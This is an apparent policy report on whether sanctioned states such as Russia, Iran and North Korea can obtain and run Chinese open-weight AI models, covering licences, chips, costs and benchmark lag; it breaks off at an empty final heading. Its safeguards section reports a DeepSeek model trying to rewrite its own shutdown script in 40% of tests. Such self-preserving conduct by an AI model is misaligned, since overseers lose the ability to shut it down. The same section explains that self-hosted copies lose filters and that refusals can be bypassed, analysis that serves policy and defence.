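# Chinese open-weight AI models and sanctioned states: access, capability gaps and the limits of safeguards

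## Open weights, sanctions and the two kinds of safeguard

An open-weight AI model is one that its developer publishes as files anyone can download, run and modify. In 2026 the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The strongest models overall come from the US companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep them on their own servers and give customers access through accounts. US sanctions law and the companies' own rules bar several governments, including those of Iran, North Korea and Russia, from using those accounts.

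A US company may be barred from serving a state, but a Chinese model nearly as good is free to download. How much the restriction achieves depends partly on how far the Chinese models trail the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given date), which most measurements put at some months. It also depends on what a government can do with the files once it has them.

Sources disagree about why Chinese companies give away such expensive products. Counterpoint Research, in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026), attributes it to different business models. US laboratories sell access at a premium and would undercut themselves by releasing their best weights, while Chinese companies use free models to win developers, cloud customers and influence. The House Homeland Security Committee, in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes a deliberate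 state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The two explanations are compatible, and the motive matters less to a sanctioned state than the free availability of the weights. Counterpoint Research also says companies prefer open weights because they can keep the model on their own premises, control their data and avoid relying on a single supplier. A sanctioned government shares all these reasons and also has no lawful way to buy the American product.

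### Weights, and what it means to open them

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. The weights start out close to random. In training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results. The model learns to refuse certain requests during this later stage.

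Running the finished model is much simpler. A short program loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. None of this requires the developer's help or knowledge. At one byte per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, though running it takes far more hardware.

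A US government evaluation shows how little contact with the developer is needed to run an open-weight model. In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, evaluated GLM-5.2, a Chinese model developed by Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers without sending any queries to Z.ai's service. They checked that their copy worked properly by reproducing the developer's published results on two benchmarks. Running a model on hardware one controls, where the developer cannot see how it is used, is called self-hosting.

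Whoever has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to improve its Persian or teach it a ministry's vocabulary. This produces a new set of weights. The House committee points out that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and that tracing the resulting versions is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

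Newspapers and companies often loosely call such models "open source". Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which anyone can rebuild the program. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and a detailed account of the training data, which few developers publish. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that "open source" mainly means "open weights" when applied to AI. The difference is small for a state that wants to use a model, but it matters more to one that wants to build its own, because it cannot learn from the weights alone how to produce the next generation.

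A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. The term describes individual models, not countries or companies. DeepSeek, for example, offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Alibaba used to release the weights of its flagship Qwen models, but *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that the newest flagship is available only through the company's own services. A sanctioned state that wants to use Qwen4-Max therefore has to ask Alibaba for access, much as it would have to ask OpenAI for access to an OpenAI model, although the two companies answer to different governments.

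### What "sanctioned state" covers

Sanctions vary widely in strength. The United States has a near-total embargo on Iran and North Korea, and US persons may not sell goods or services there without permission. The narrow exceptions include food, medicine and, for Iran, some tools for personal communication over the internet. A US AI company that opened an account for an Iranian ministry would break the law.

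Washington and its allies have instead restricted trade with Russia sector by sector since 2014, and far more heavily since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The measures cover major banks, much of the energy and defence industries, advanced chips and computers, and some business software and IT services. Trade outside the listed sectors and companies can still be legal, except in the occupied Ukrainian regions of Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk, which are under a near-total embargo. OpenAI and Anthropic go further than the law requires and leave Russia off their lists of supported countries, along with mainland China.

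Three other countries often appear on lists of sanctioned states, but their positions have diverged. Cuba has been under a US embargo since the 1960s, and Congress wrote it into law in 1996, so no president can fully lift it alone. Syria has largely left the group. President Trump ended the main sanctions programme in June 2025, and Congress repealed the Caesar Act, the harshest of the Syria laws, that December, though measures against the former president Bashar al-Assad and his circle stayed in place. Belarus faces export controls close to those on Russia, but in 2025 the US eased its measures against the national airline and the potash trade. This was the situation at the start of 2026, and it can change at short notice.

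China is not under an embargo, but the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to it and puts individual Chinese companies on trade restriction lists. The best known is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the department refuses most applications. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is on the list, as the House committee notes. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to obtain American chips but does not prevent it from publishing a model, and CAISI was still able to download one.

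Other US measures have narrower aims. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued an order on DeepSeek. According to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), the order restricts the company and its models in federal civilian procurement. It does not affect what Iran or North Korea can download.

These instruments are poorly suited to open-weight releases. Embargoes apply to US persons and US-origin goods, and they reach foreign companies mostly through the threat of penalties for doing business with the target. A Chinese developer that posts model weights for public download has not obviously done business with anyone, since it has no customer to check and no payment for a bank to block.

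### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers use two kinds of safeguard to protect their models against misuse. A model-level safeguard is a tendency trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon. A system-level safeguard works outside the weights, in the service customers use to access the model. These safeguards include account checks, filters on questions and answers, and monitoring for patterns of misuse.

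Suppose someone asks a hosted model for working code to break into a named company's mail server. The provider has already checked the account and may have refused access because of the person's country. A filter, often a smaller AI model trained for this, checks the request and can block it. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse because of its own training. If the model complies, a second filter can block the answer. If that also fails, the provider's staff may still notice a series of similar requests in the logs and close the account.

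Suppose the same person sends the same request to a copy of an open-weight model in their own data centre. There is no account or outside filter, and the only logs are their own. Of the steps above, only the model's own refusal remains, and CAISI warns that people who host a model themselves can get around that too.

CAISI built its tests around this difference. To measure raw ability, it switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, because blocked requests would have hidden what the models could do. To measure safeguards, it tested the US models as released to the public, with their filters on, and ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without added protection, since a self-hosted copy would have none. The safeguard results therefore compare filtered US services with unfiltered Chinese models. This is the right comparison for a sanctioned state, but it would be unfair to the Chinese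 companies' own hosted services, which may also have filters.

The outer layer contributes more for some behaviours than for others. ChinaTechNews cites an evaluation by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters active. The test did not involve a malicious user, so the figures do not apply to misuse, but they show that tests of a hosted service can be a poor guide to how the same weights behave elsewhere.

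DeepSeek has since written the distinction into its release policy. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company now assesses downloadable models and its online service separately, so approval for the online service no longer implies approval for download. It also reports that DeepSeek must test any candidate for open release without service-level safeguards.

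### The main Chinese open-weight models of 2026

Releases came quickly during the year. DeepSeek previewed its V4 generation in April and released the finished V4 Pro in August (DeepSeek, 2026). Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 within about two months, but held back the newer model's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July and released a successor's weights by early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

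The models vary widely in size and licence. Particle.news' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.2 Open-Weight Model Trained on Huawei Chips* reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and share the files with very few conditions. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters and the company's own licence. Alibaba offers a small model on permissive terms and a very large one with restrictions, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. In *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, Faisal (2026) reported in December that the first open Qwen4 model is also small and permissively licensed.

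| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Preview 24 April, final version 13 August | – | MIT (the company's usual licence) | DeepSeek; ChinaTechNews |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | 744 billion | MIT | CAISI; Particle.news |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Announced 16 July, weights due 27 July | 2.8 trillion | – | Counterpoint Research |
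| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | August | 2.4 trillion | Alibaba's own, with limits | eWeek |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August, weights after a two-week delay | – | – | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Early November | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own | Moonshot AI; TechNode |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 4 December | About 35 billion | Apache 2.0 (permissive) | Faisal |

Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses about 3.8 billion of its 35 billion. This reduces the computation needed, but the hardware still has to hold all the weights.

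This list will soon be out of date. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, launched a 2.74-trillion-parameter model called M4 on 3 December. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* reports that the company has promised to release the weights after safety evaluations, which it hopes will take weeks. Until then M4 is a closed model, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis classifies it as one, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). The same article already includes scores for a model called GLM-5.4.

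### Four conditions for substitution

A state can replace a restricted American model with a Chinese open-weight one only if four conditions hold.

1. Can the state get the model? The developer must have published the weights, and someone acting for the state must be able to copy them. Kimi K3.1 Pro passes the first half of this test and Qwen4-Max fails it.
2. Can it run the model? This takes suitable chips, electricity and people who know how to keep such a system working, at the scale the state has in mind. One copy for a small team of specialists is a much lighter demand than a service for a whole civil service.
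3. Is the model good enough for the task? A place in the rankings does not settle this. A model a year behind the frontier may translate captured documents perfectly well and still fail to find a new flaw in a well-defended network.
4. Do the safeguards get in the way? For most government work they never come into play, because no model refuses to summarise a report or tidy up a spreadsheet. The condition matters for attacks, weapons and other work that developers train their models to decline.

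If any answer is no, the US restriction still puts the state at a disadvantage for that task. The result can therefore differ between Russia and North Korea, and between a propaganda office and a hacking unit in the same country. The second and third conditions are also hard to meet together, because the largest models are the most likely to be good enough but the hardest to run. A smaller model like Qwen4-35B-A3B can run on a home computer but is less likely to be good enough.

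Once a state has copied a model's weights, neither Washington nor Beijing can take the copy back, so the first condition stays met for models already published. The third condition can lapse as defences improve. A model that could break into most networks in the summer may achieve little by the following spring if defenders have used a better model to repair their software over the winter.

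## What it takes to obtain and run the models under sanctions

To run an open-weight model itself, a state has to download the files, load them onto suitable chips, find the staff and electricity to keep the system running, and repeat the process when a better model appears. It also has to decide whether to comply with the licence. Sanctions barely affect the download or the licence. They mainly limit access to chips, and how much this matters depends on the scale of use. One copy of a strong model can run on a single server, but a service for a large ministry can need hundreds of chips.

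### Downloading the files

Z.ai's page for its GLM-5 models, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, links to copies on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China. Hugging Face is an American company and has to follow US sanctions law. ModelScope is subject to Chinese law, so a block on Hugging Face would leave the ModelScope copy in place.

The model files are large but manageable. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Downloading it would take about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second, or about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Once one copy is in the country, people there can make more without an internet connection.

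Copies also spread quickly. The Italian IT company noze reports in its article *GLM-5.3* that the model's weights were released on 25 August 2026. By 2 September, the main model had 94,403 downloads and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash had 441,348. Some of those are repeat or automated downloads, but there are far too many separate copies for anyone to track. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

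### What the licences allow

The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 does not exclude any country or purpose, and requires only that the copyright notice stay with the files. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the model, *GLM-5.2*, describes the licence as having "no regional limits".

Some newer Chinese licences are stricter, mostly towards large companies that sell access to models. Moonshot AI's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial products display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, Willison notes, a company that sells access to models and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 adds a requirement only for model hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue, according to noze. They must pass a security review whose scope Z.ai decides. GLM-5.3-Flash keeps the plain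 MIT licence. MiniMax banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission, according to *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* on the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning. TMTPost's *免费的代价* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, describes the trend as open licences turning into a way to charge.

The K3 and GLM-5.3 conditions are not aimed at governments. On a plain reading, a ministry that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff needs no agreement, because it is not selling access to the model. The conditions could, however, apply to a state-controlled company. Both clauses would probably apply to Sber, Russia's largest bank, which sells AI services and earns well over $10 billion a year.

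A state loses little by ignoring a licence. The model files contain no mechanism to check whether a user has permission. To enforce its terms, Moonshot would have to learn of the use, find a court with jurisdiction over the user and collect damages from a foreign government. Its main practical penalty is to refuse future business, which matters only if the user wants to do business with Moonshot.

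The stricter licences may even make sanctions more effective against companies that follow the licence terms. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that a contract to host a model is clearly a form of doing business. If Washington put Moonshot on a list of companies that US persons may not deal with, the ban would cover its paid agreements with American hosts. The same reasoning applies to a contract between Moonshot and a Russian bank, but not to an anonymous download.

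### How much memory a model needs

The chips that run a model read its weights many times a second, so the weights must be stored in the chips' own fast memory. A common yardstick is Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip usually installed eight to a server. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the minimum number needed is the size of the weights in GB divided by 141, rounded up.

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take up 744 GB at one byte each. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the weights alone need six of them. A standard server of eight has 1,128 GB, which leaves 384 GB free. The model needs part of that space to store intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it does not have to recompute them for the next one. These results take more memory with long documents and many simultaneous users.

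Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers usually train models at two bytes per weight, which allows 65,536 different values. One byte allows 256 and half a byte only 16, so small groups of weights share a scaling factor that restores some of the lost range. Halving the bits halves the memory and lets the chips read the weights faster, but the model loses some accuracy.

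Storing each weight in one byte instead of two seems to reduce performance only slightly. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. The results matched Z.ai's published scores, which suggests that quantization had done little damage. Moonshot went further and trained Kimi K3 to work at half a byte per weight. According to the model's official page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company applied quantization throughout the later stages of training so the network could adjust to the less precise numbers.

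Half-byte files are somewhat larger than simple arithmetic suggests, because they include scaling factors and because developers keep some parts at higher precision. Hyperstack, a cloud company, calculates about 1.4 terabytes for K3 before overhead, which would fit on 10 H200s. The actual size is 1.56 terabytes, which requires 12. FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* gives about 410 GB for a half-byte GLM-5.2, compared with 372 GB by simple division.

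| Model | Bytes per weight | Weights by simple arithmetic | H200 chips for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion) | 2 | 1,488 GB | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | 744 GB | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | ½ | 372 GB (about 410 in practice) | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 1 | 2,800 GB | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | ½ | 1,400 GB (1,560 in practice) | 10 (12 in practice) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (320 billion) | 1 | 320 GB | 3 |
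| GLM-5.3-Flash | ½ | 160 GB | 2 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (35 billion) | 1 | 35 GB | 1 |

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts. For each token, a small part of the network selects a few experts, and the other experts are not used. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of 744 billion. Each active weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so GLM-5.2 needs about 80 billion operations per token, while a conventional model of the same size would need nearly 1.5 trillion. The next token may use different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

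These two techniques let such large models run on so few machines. At two bytes per weight, K3 would need 40 H200s just to hold its weights, and without its mixture-of-experts design it would do about 27 times as much arithmetic per token.

### From one copy to a whole ministry

vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of recommended settings from a free program for running models, gives two servers of eight H200s as a working configuration. A user who posted a detailed report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page in the summer of 2026 ran K3 on exactly that hardware, with a different free program. The 16 chips held the weights with room for about 309,000 tokens of working memory, shared among all users. That is less than a third of the million-token document the model can in principle handle.

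Speed was the larger problem. With one request, the system produced 16.8 tokens per second, or a little over 12 English words. With 54 requests at once, it produced about 147 tokens per second in total. Total output rises because the chips can read a weight once and apply it to several requests, but each request takes longer. The user blamed the low single-request speed on the H200's lack of circuits for half-byte numbers, which forces it to convert them during processing. Newer Nvidia chips have those circuits. A state limited to older hardware therefore gets less from each chip even when the model fits.

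At 147 tokens per second, the two servers produce about 12.7 million tokens a day. A ministry whose 10,000 staff each ask 20 questions a day would need 400 million tokens a day if each answer, including the reasoning the model writes out first, takes 2,000 tokens. That would require 32 of these two-server installations, or 512 chips, even if the staff spread their questions evenly over day and night. The estimate is probably too high for a well-run service, since the user's output was still rising at 54 requests and better settings would raise it further. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips for K3 because the model runs more efficiently that way.

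AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, need even more computing power than human users because they do not stop to read the answers. A thousand agents each writing 16.8 tokens per second around the clock would need the output of about 114 of the user's installations, or about 1,800 chips. A shortage of chips hurts a sanctioned state most when it wants to run many agents. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) likewise argues that in a conflict between the United States and China, the stock of chips determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast they work, which comparisons of test scores leave out.

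Smaller models ease the problem considerably. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reports that Flash has 320 billion parameters, uses 18 billion of them at a time and is ten times more cost-efficient than its predecessor. At one byte per weight, it fits on three H200s. A server with eight would have over 800 GB left for working memory, so it could serve many more users at once with Flash than with GLM-5.2. Flash also needs less than half as much computation per token as GLM-5.2. For routine office work, a government short of chips would probably do better with many copies of Flash than with a few of K3. The largest models make more sense for a small team that has a hard problem and may need only one copy.

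The hardware does not have to be American either. Z.ai's *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* reports that the company ran the model's public preview entirely on Chinese AI chips, and noze lists three software packages for running GLM-5.3 on Huawei's Ascend chips. FlagOS, a Chinese software project, tested GLM-5.2 on chips from the Chinese company MetaX. The model scored 84.3% on a graduate-level science test, against 85.9% on Nvidia hardware, a difference of three answers on a 198-question test. These results are not evidence that any sanctioned state has Chinese AI chips in useful numbers, and China has too few advanced chips for its own developers.

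### What Russia, Iran and North Korea have to run them on

Published figures on the three states' AI hardware are sparse and mostly old, and none show how many chips a government could use today.

Russia has the best-documented computing capacity. In November 2021 the TOP500 list, a ranking of the world's fastest publicly reported supercomputers, included seven Russian machines. The fastest, Chervonenkis, belonged to the internet company Yandex and had 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips with 80 GB of memory each. FriendliAI lists a server of eight such chips as enough for the half-byte version of GLM-5.2, so Chervonenkis could in principle hold 199 copies. They would run slowly, because the A100 dates from 2020 and lacks circuits for the number formats these models use. Yandex also needs its machines for its own products. No reliable public count exists of the chips Russian companies have added since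 the 2022 export restrictions, or of the older chips that still work. Even so, it is safe to assume that Russia can run several copies of any current open-weight model.

Much less is publicly known about Iran's computing power. In May 2021 officials unveiled Simorgh, a supercomputer at Amirkabir University in Tehran, with an announced speed of 0.56 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). Chervonenkis reached 21.5 petaflops on the TOP500's test. Both figures measure the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations, so they are a poor guide to performance on AI work. Simorgh's speed also gives little indication of how many AI chips Iranian companies, universities and security services have in total.

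North Korea publishes no figures, and outside estimates are little better than guesses. It also faces the tightest formal restrictions. A UN Security Council resolution of December 2017 bars all member states, including China, from supplying it with machinery and electrical equipment, which include computers and chips. US and allied controls on sales to Russia do not bind China in that way.

The missing figures matter less for judging whether a state can run a single copy than whether it can run a large service. Eight modern chips fit in one server about the size of a small refrigerator, and no outside survey could rule out that a government has one. A cluster of several thousand chips is much harder to assemble or hide. Planners could reasonably assume that all three states can run something like GLM-5.2 for a few specialists, and doubt that Iran or North Korea could offer it to a whole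 civil service. Both judgements are inferred from the model's small hardware requirement, because direct evidence is lacking.

### Staff, electricity and updates

Running a large model takes a few competent engineers, who can learn a good deal from what other users publish. The user who ran K3 on 16 H200s first tried another program, which failed because a fault made it load 130 GB of weights onto each chip when about 98 GB should have been enough. The second program worked after two fixes to the setup, and the model was ready 13 minutes after a cold start. The user then published the working settings and scripts. Russia's large technology companies already train their own models, so they have people who can do this. Iran has strong university programmes in computer science. Both countries may find it harder to keep such people from emigrating than to train them.

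Adapting a model takes more hardware than running it. A common rule of thumb for full fine-tuning is 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program stores corrections and running averages alongside the weights. For GLM-5.2 that comes to about 11.9 terabytes, or the memory of 85 H200s. Lighter methods adjust only a small set of added weights and need far less memory, so a state that could not retrain the whole model could still make simple adaptations.

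Running one copy of a model takes little electricity. A server of eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly the average consumption of eight American homes. The ministry with 512 chips would need an uninterrupted supply of about 640 kilowatts, not counting cooling. That is a problem in Iran, which has had repeated power cuts in recent years, and a bigger one in North Korea, though either government could give a favoured data centre priority over its citizens.

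A sanctioned state that wants a better model than the one it has downloaded has to wait for a Chinese company to publish one, and US chip controls can delay those releases. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites insiders who say that Z.ai has moved GLM-5.5 from November to the end of the year and that new US restrictions on renting American chips abroad could delay it into 2027. Moonshot relied on such chips to develop K3. If it loses all access to them, the gap between its top models could grow from six months to twelve or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

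Beijing could also interrupt the supply. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts had warned China might soon change its rules on open weights, as the models' growing abilities raised security concerns.

### Using a Chinese company's service instead

A state without enough chips can, in principle, use a model running on someone else's chips. Z.ai and Moonshot sell access to their models over the internet, and other companies host them too. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At that price, the imaginary ministry's 400 million tokens a day would cost about $6,000, plus the charge for reading the questions, and the ministry would need no servers of its own.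 Hosted services can also be faster. K3 ran at about 40 tokens per second when hosted, according to the benchmark notes that noze describes, more than twice the speed the user got from 16 H200s.

In exchange, the customer gives up secrecy and independence and is again subject to the provider's filters and logging. A defence ministry's questions show what it is working on and what it does not know, and few governments would want even a friendly power to have that record. A provider is also more exposed to the threat of US penalties than a publisher of free model weights.

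The provider can also cut off the service suddenly. Khawam recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. A Chinese company could likewise cut off a foreign ministry's access if Beijing ordered it to.

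## How far the models trail the frontier in general ability

Estimates of how far Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier vary widely, even for a single model. They measure capability lag, the time between the release of a frontier model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the estimates range from about two months to about eight. The low figures come from DeepSeek's own results and a popular public index, and the high one comes from US government testers. The estimates differ mostly because the testers chose different tests and ran them differently.

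### Developers' claims and independent results

When DeepSeek previewed V4 Pro in April 2026, the model was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old, according to DeepSeek's technical report. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026) rated the model the most capable Chinese one it had tested, but placed it near GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

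In June, Z.ai made a bolder claim for GLM-5.2, placing it between Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then less than three weeks old. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai made its claim in the context of coding, where CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model. But on PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

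Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, advertised "frontier performance" for Kimi K3, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company said the model performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then five weeks old. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* concluded that the commanding American lead was gone. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested K3 independently and found it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were seven and twelve weeks old, but behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI's own test of K3, made with the UK AI Security Institute, covered cyber attack skills and did not estimate how far the model trails in general ability.

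Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of its test results, scored out of 100. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses these scores to estimate each open model's lag in months, by finding the first closed model that scored as high. scaling01 did a similar calculation for K3, and another on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains.

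| Model | Developer's claim | CAISI | Artificial Analysis scores | Epoch-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months | About 8 months | 2.2 months | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Under 3 weeks to 2 months (coding) | About 6 months | 3.4 months | – |
| Kimi K3 | About 5 weeks | – | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |

K3's lag is given in ranges because companies release models at intervals rather than continuously. On the Epoch-style scale, K3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Its lag is 5.3 months counting from the weaker of the two and 4.4 months counting from the stronger.

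### Where the gap is narrow and where it is wide

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine tests. Eight of them measure general ability, and the ninth, a cyber test, also showed a wide gap.

| Test | Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | 96% | 94% | 99% |
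| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |

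V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests. It came within six points of GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, on every test listed through FrontierScience, but trailed it by 34 and 33 points on the last two.

Some of the near parity is a ceiling effect, because a test can't show much difference between two models that both get almost every question right. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA-Diamond from its index in September for this reason. FrontierScience is more informative because both models still miss at least a fifth of its questions. The gap on that test is only five points.

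The two widest gaps are on tests whose questions are not public, which suggests that Chinese developers have an advantage on public ones. But the tests also differ in other ways, since PortBench requires a long series of correct steps and ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles meant to be unlike anything in the training data. There was also a large gap on the cyber test, which uses publicly available challenges, so secrecy cannot fully explain the gaps.

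Other Chinese models show the same unevenness. In late 2025, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one mathematics contest (93% against 92%) but seven points behind on SWE-Bench Verified. The Decoder reported in July that Kimi K3 ranked first in human preference for web page code. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of expert mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. Interconnects AI describes open models as very far behind on a few tests of unfamiliar tasks, including ARC-AGI-2, and unexpectedly strong on many others. It adds that users notice the weakness in practice, for instance when they have to restart an agent more often because a long job has gone off course.

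### How CAISI puts models on one scale

CAISI combines these different results using item response theory, a method from school testing. Pupils' raw marks on different exams are not comparable, because one exam may have been easier. The method estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit all the answers. CAISI treats the models as pupils and the test tasks as questions.

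The probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task solves it half the time. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

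CAISI reports ability in points, with every 400 points representing a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times higher (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5's rate should be about 61%, while on an easy task the rate rises only from 90% to 99%. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true factor is probably between 11 and 18.

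CAISI estimates how far a Chinese model lags by plotting ability against release date and finding the first US frontier model to reach the same level, which for V4 Pro was GPT-5. CAISI also fits a straight line through each country's successive record-setting models, and the US line is roughly eight months ahead.

The scores in the table suggest a smaller gap than a factor of 14 because they average over tasks of different difficulty. On PortBench, for instance, moving from 44% to 78% multiplies the odds of success by only 4.5. Suppose both models solve everything in the easiest third of a test and nothing in the hardest third, and V4 Pro solves half of the rest. If GPT-5.5's odds on that middle third are 14 times better, it scores about 64% overall, compared with 50% for V4 Pro.

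A more serious weakness is that the formula gives each model a single ability score across all fields. V4 Pro scores 199 points below Opus 4.6 overall, yet it beat Opus 4.6 at contest mathematics. CAISI weights its five fields (cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) equally, and different weights would change the total. A ministry that mainly needs help with calculations would learn more from the mathematics scores than from the overall score of 800.

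### Contamination, selective reporting and test conditions

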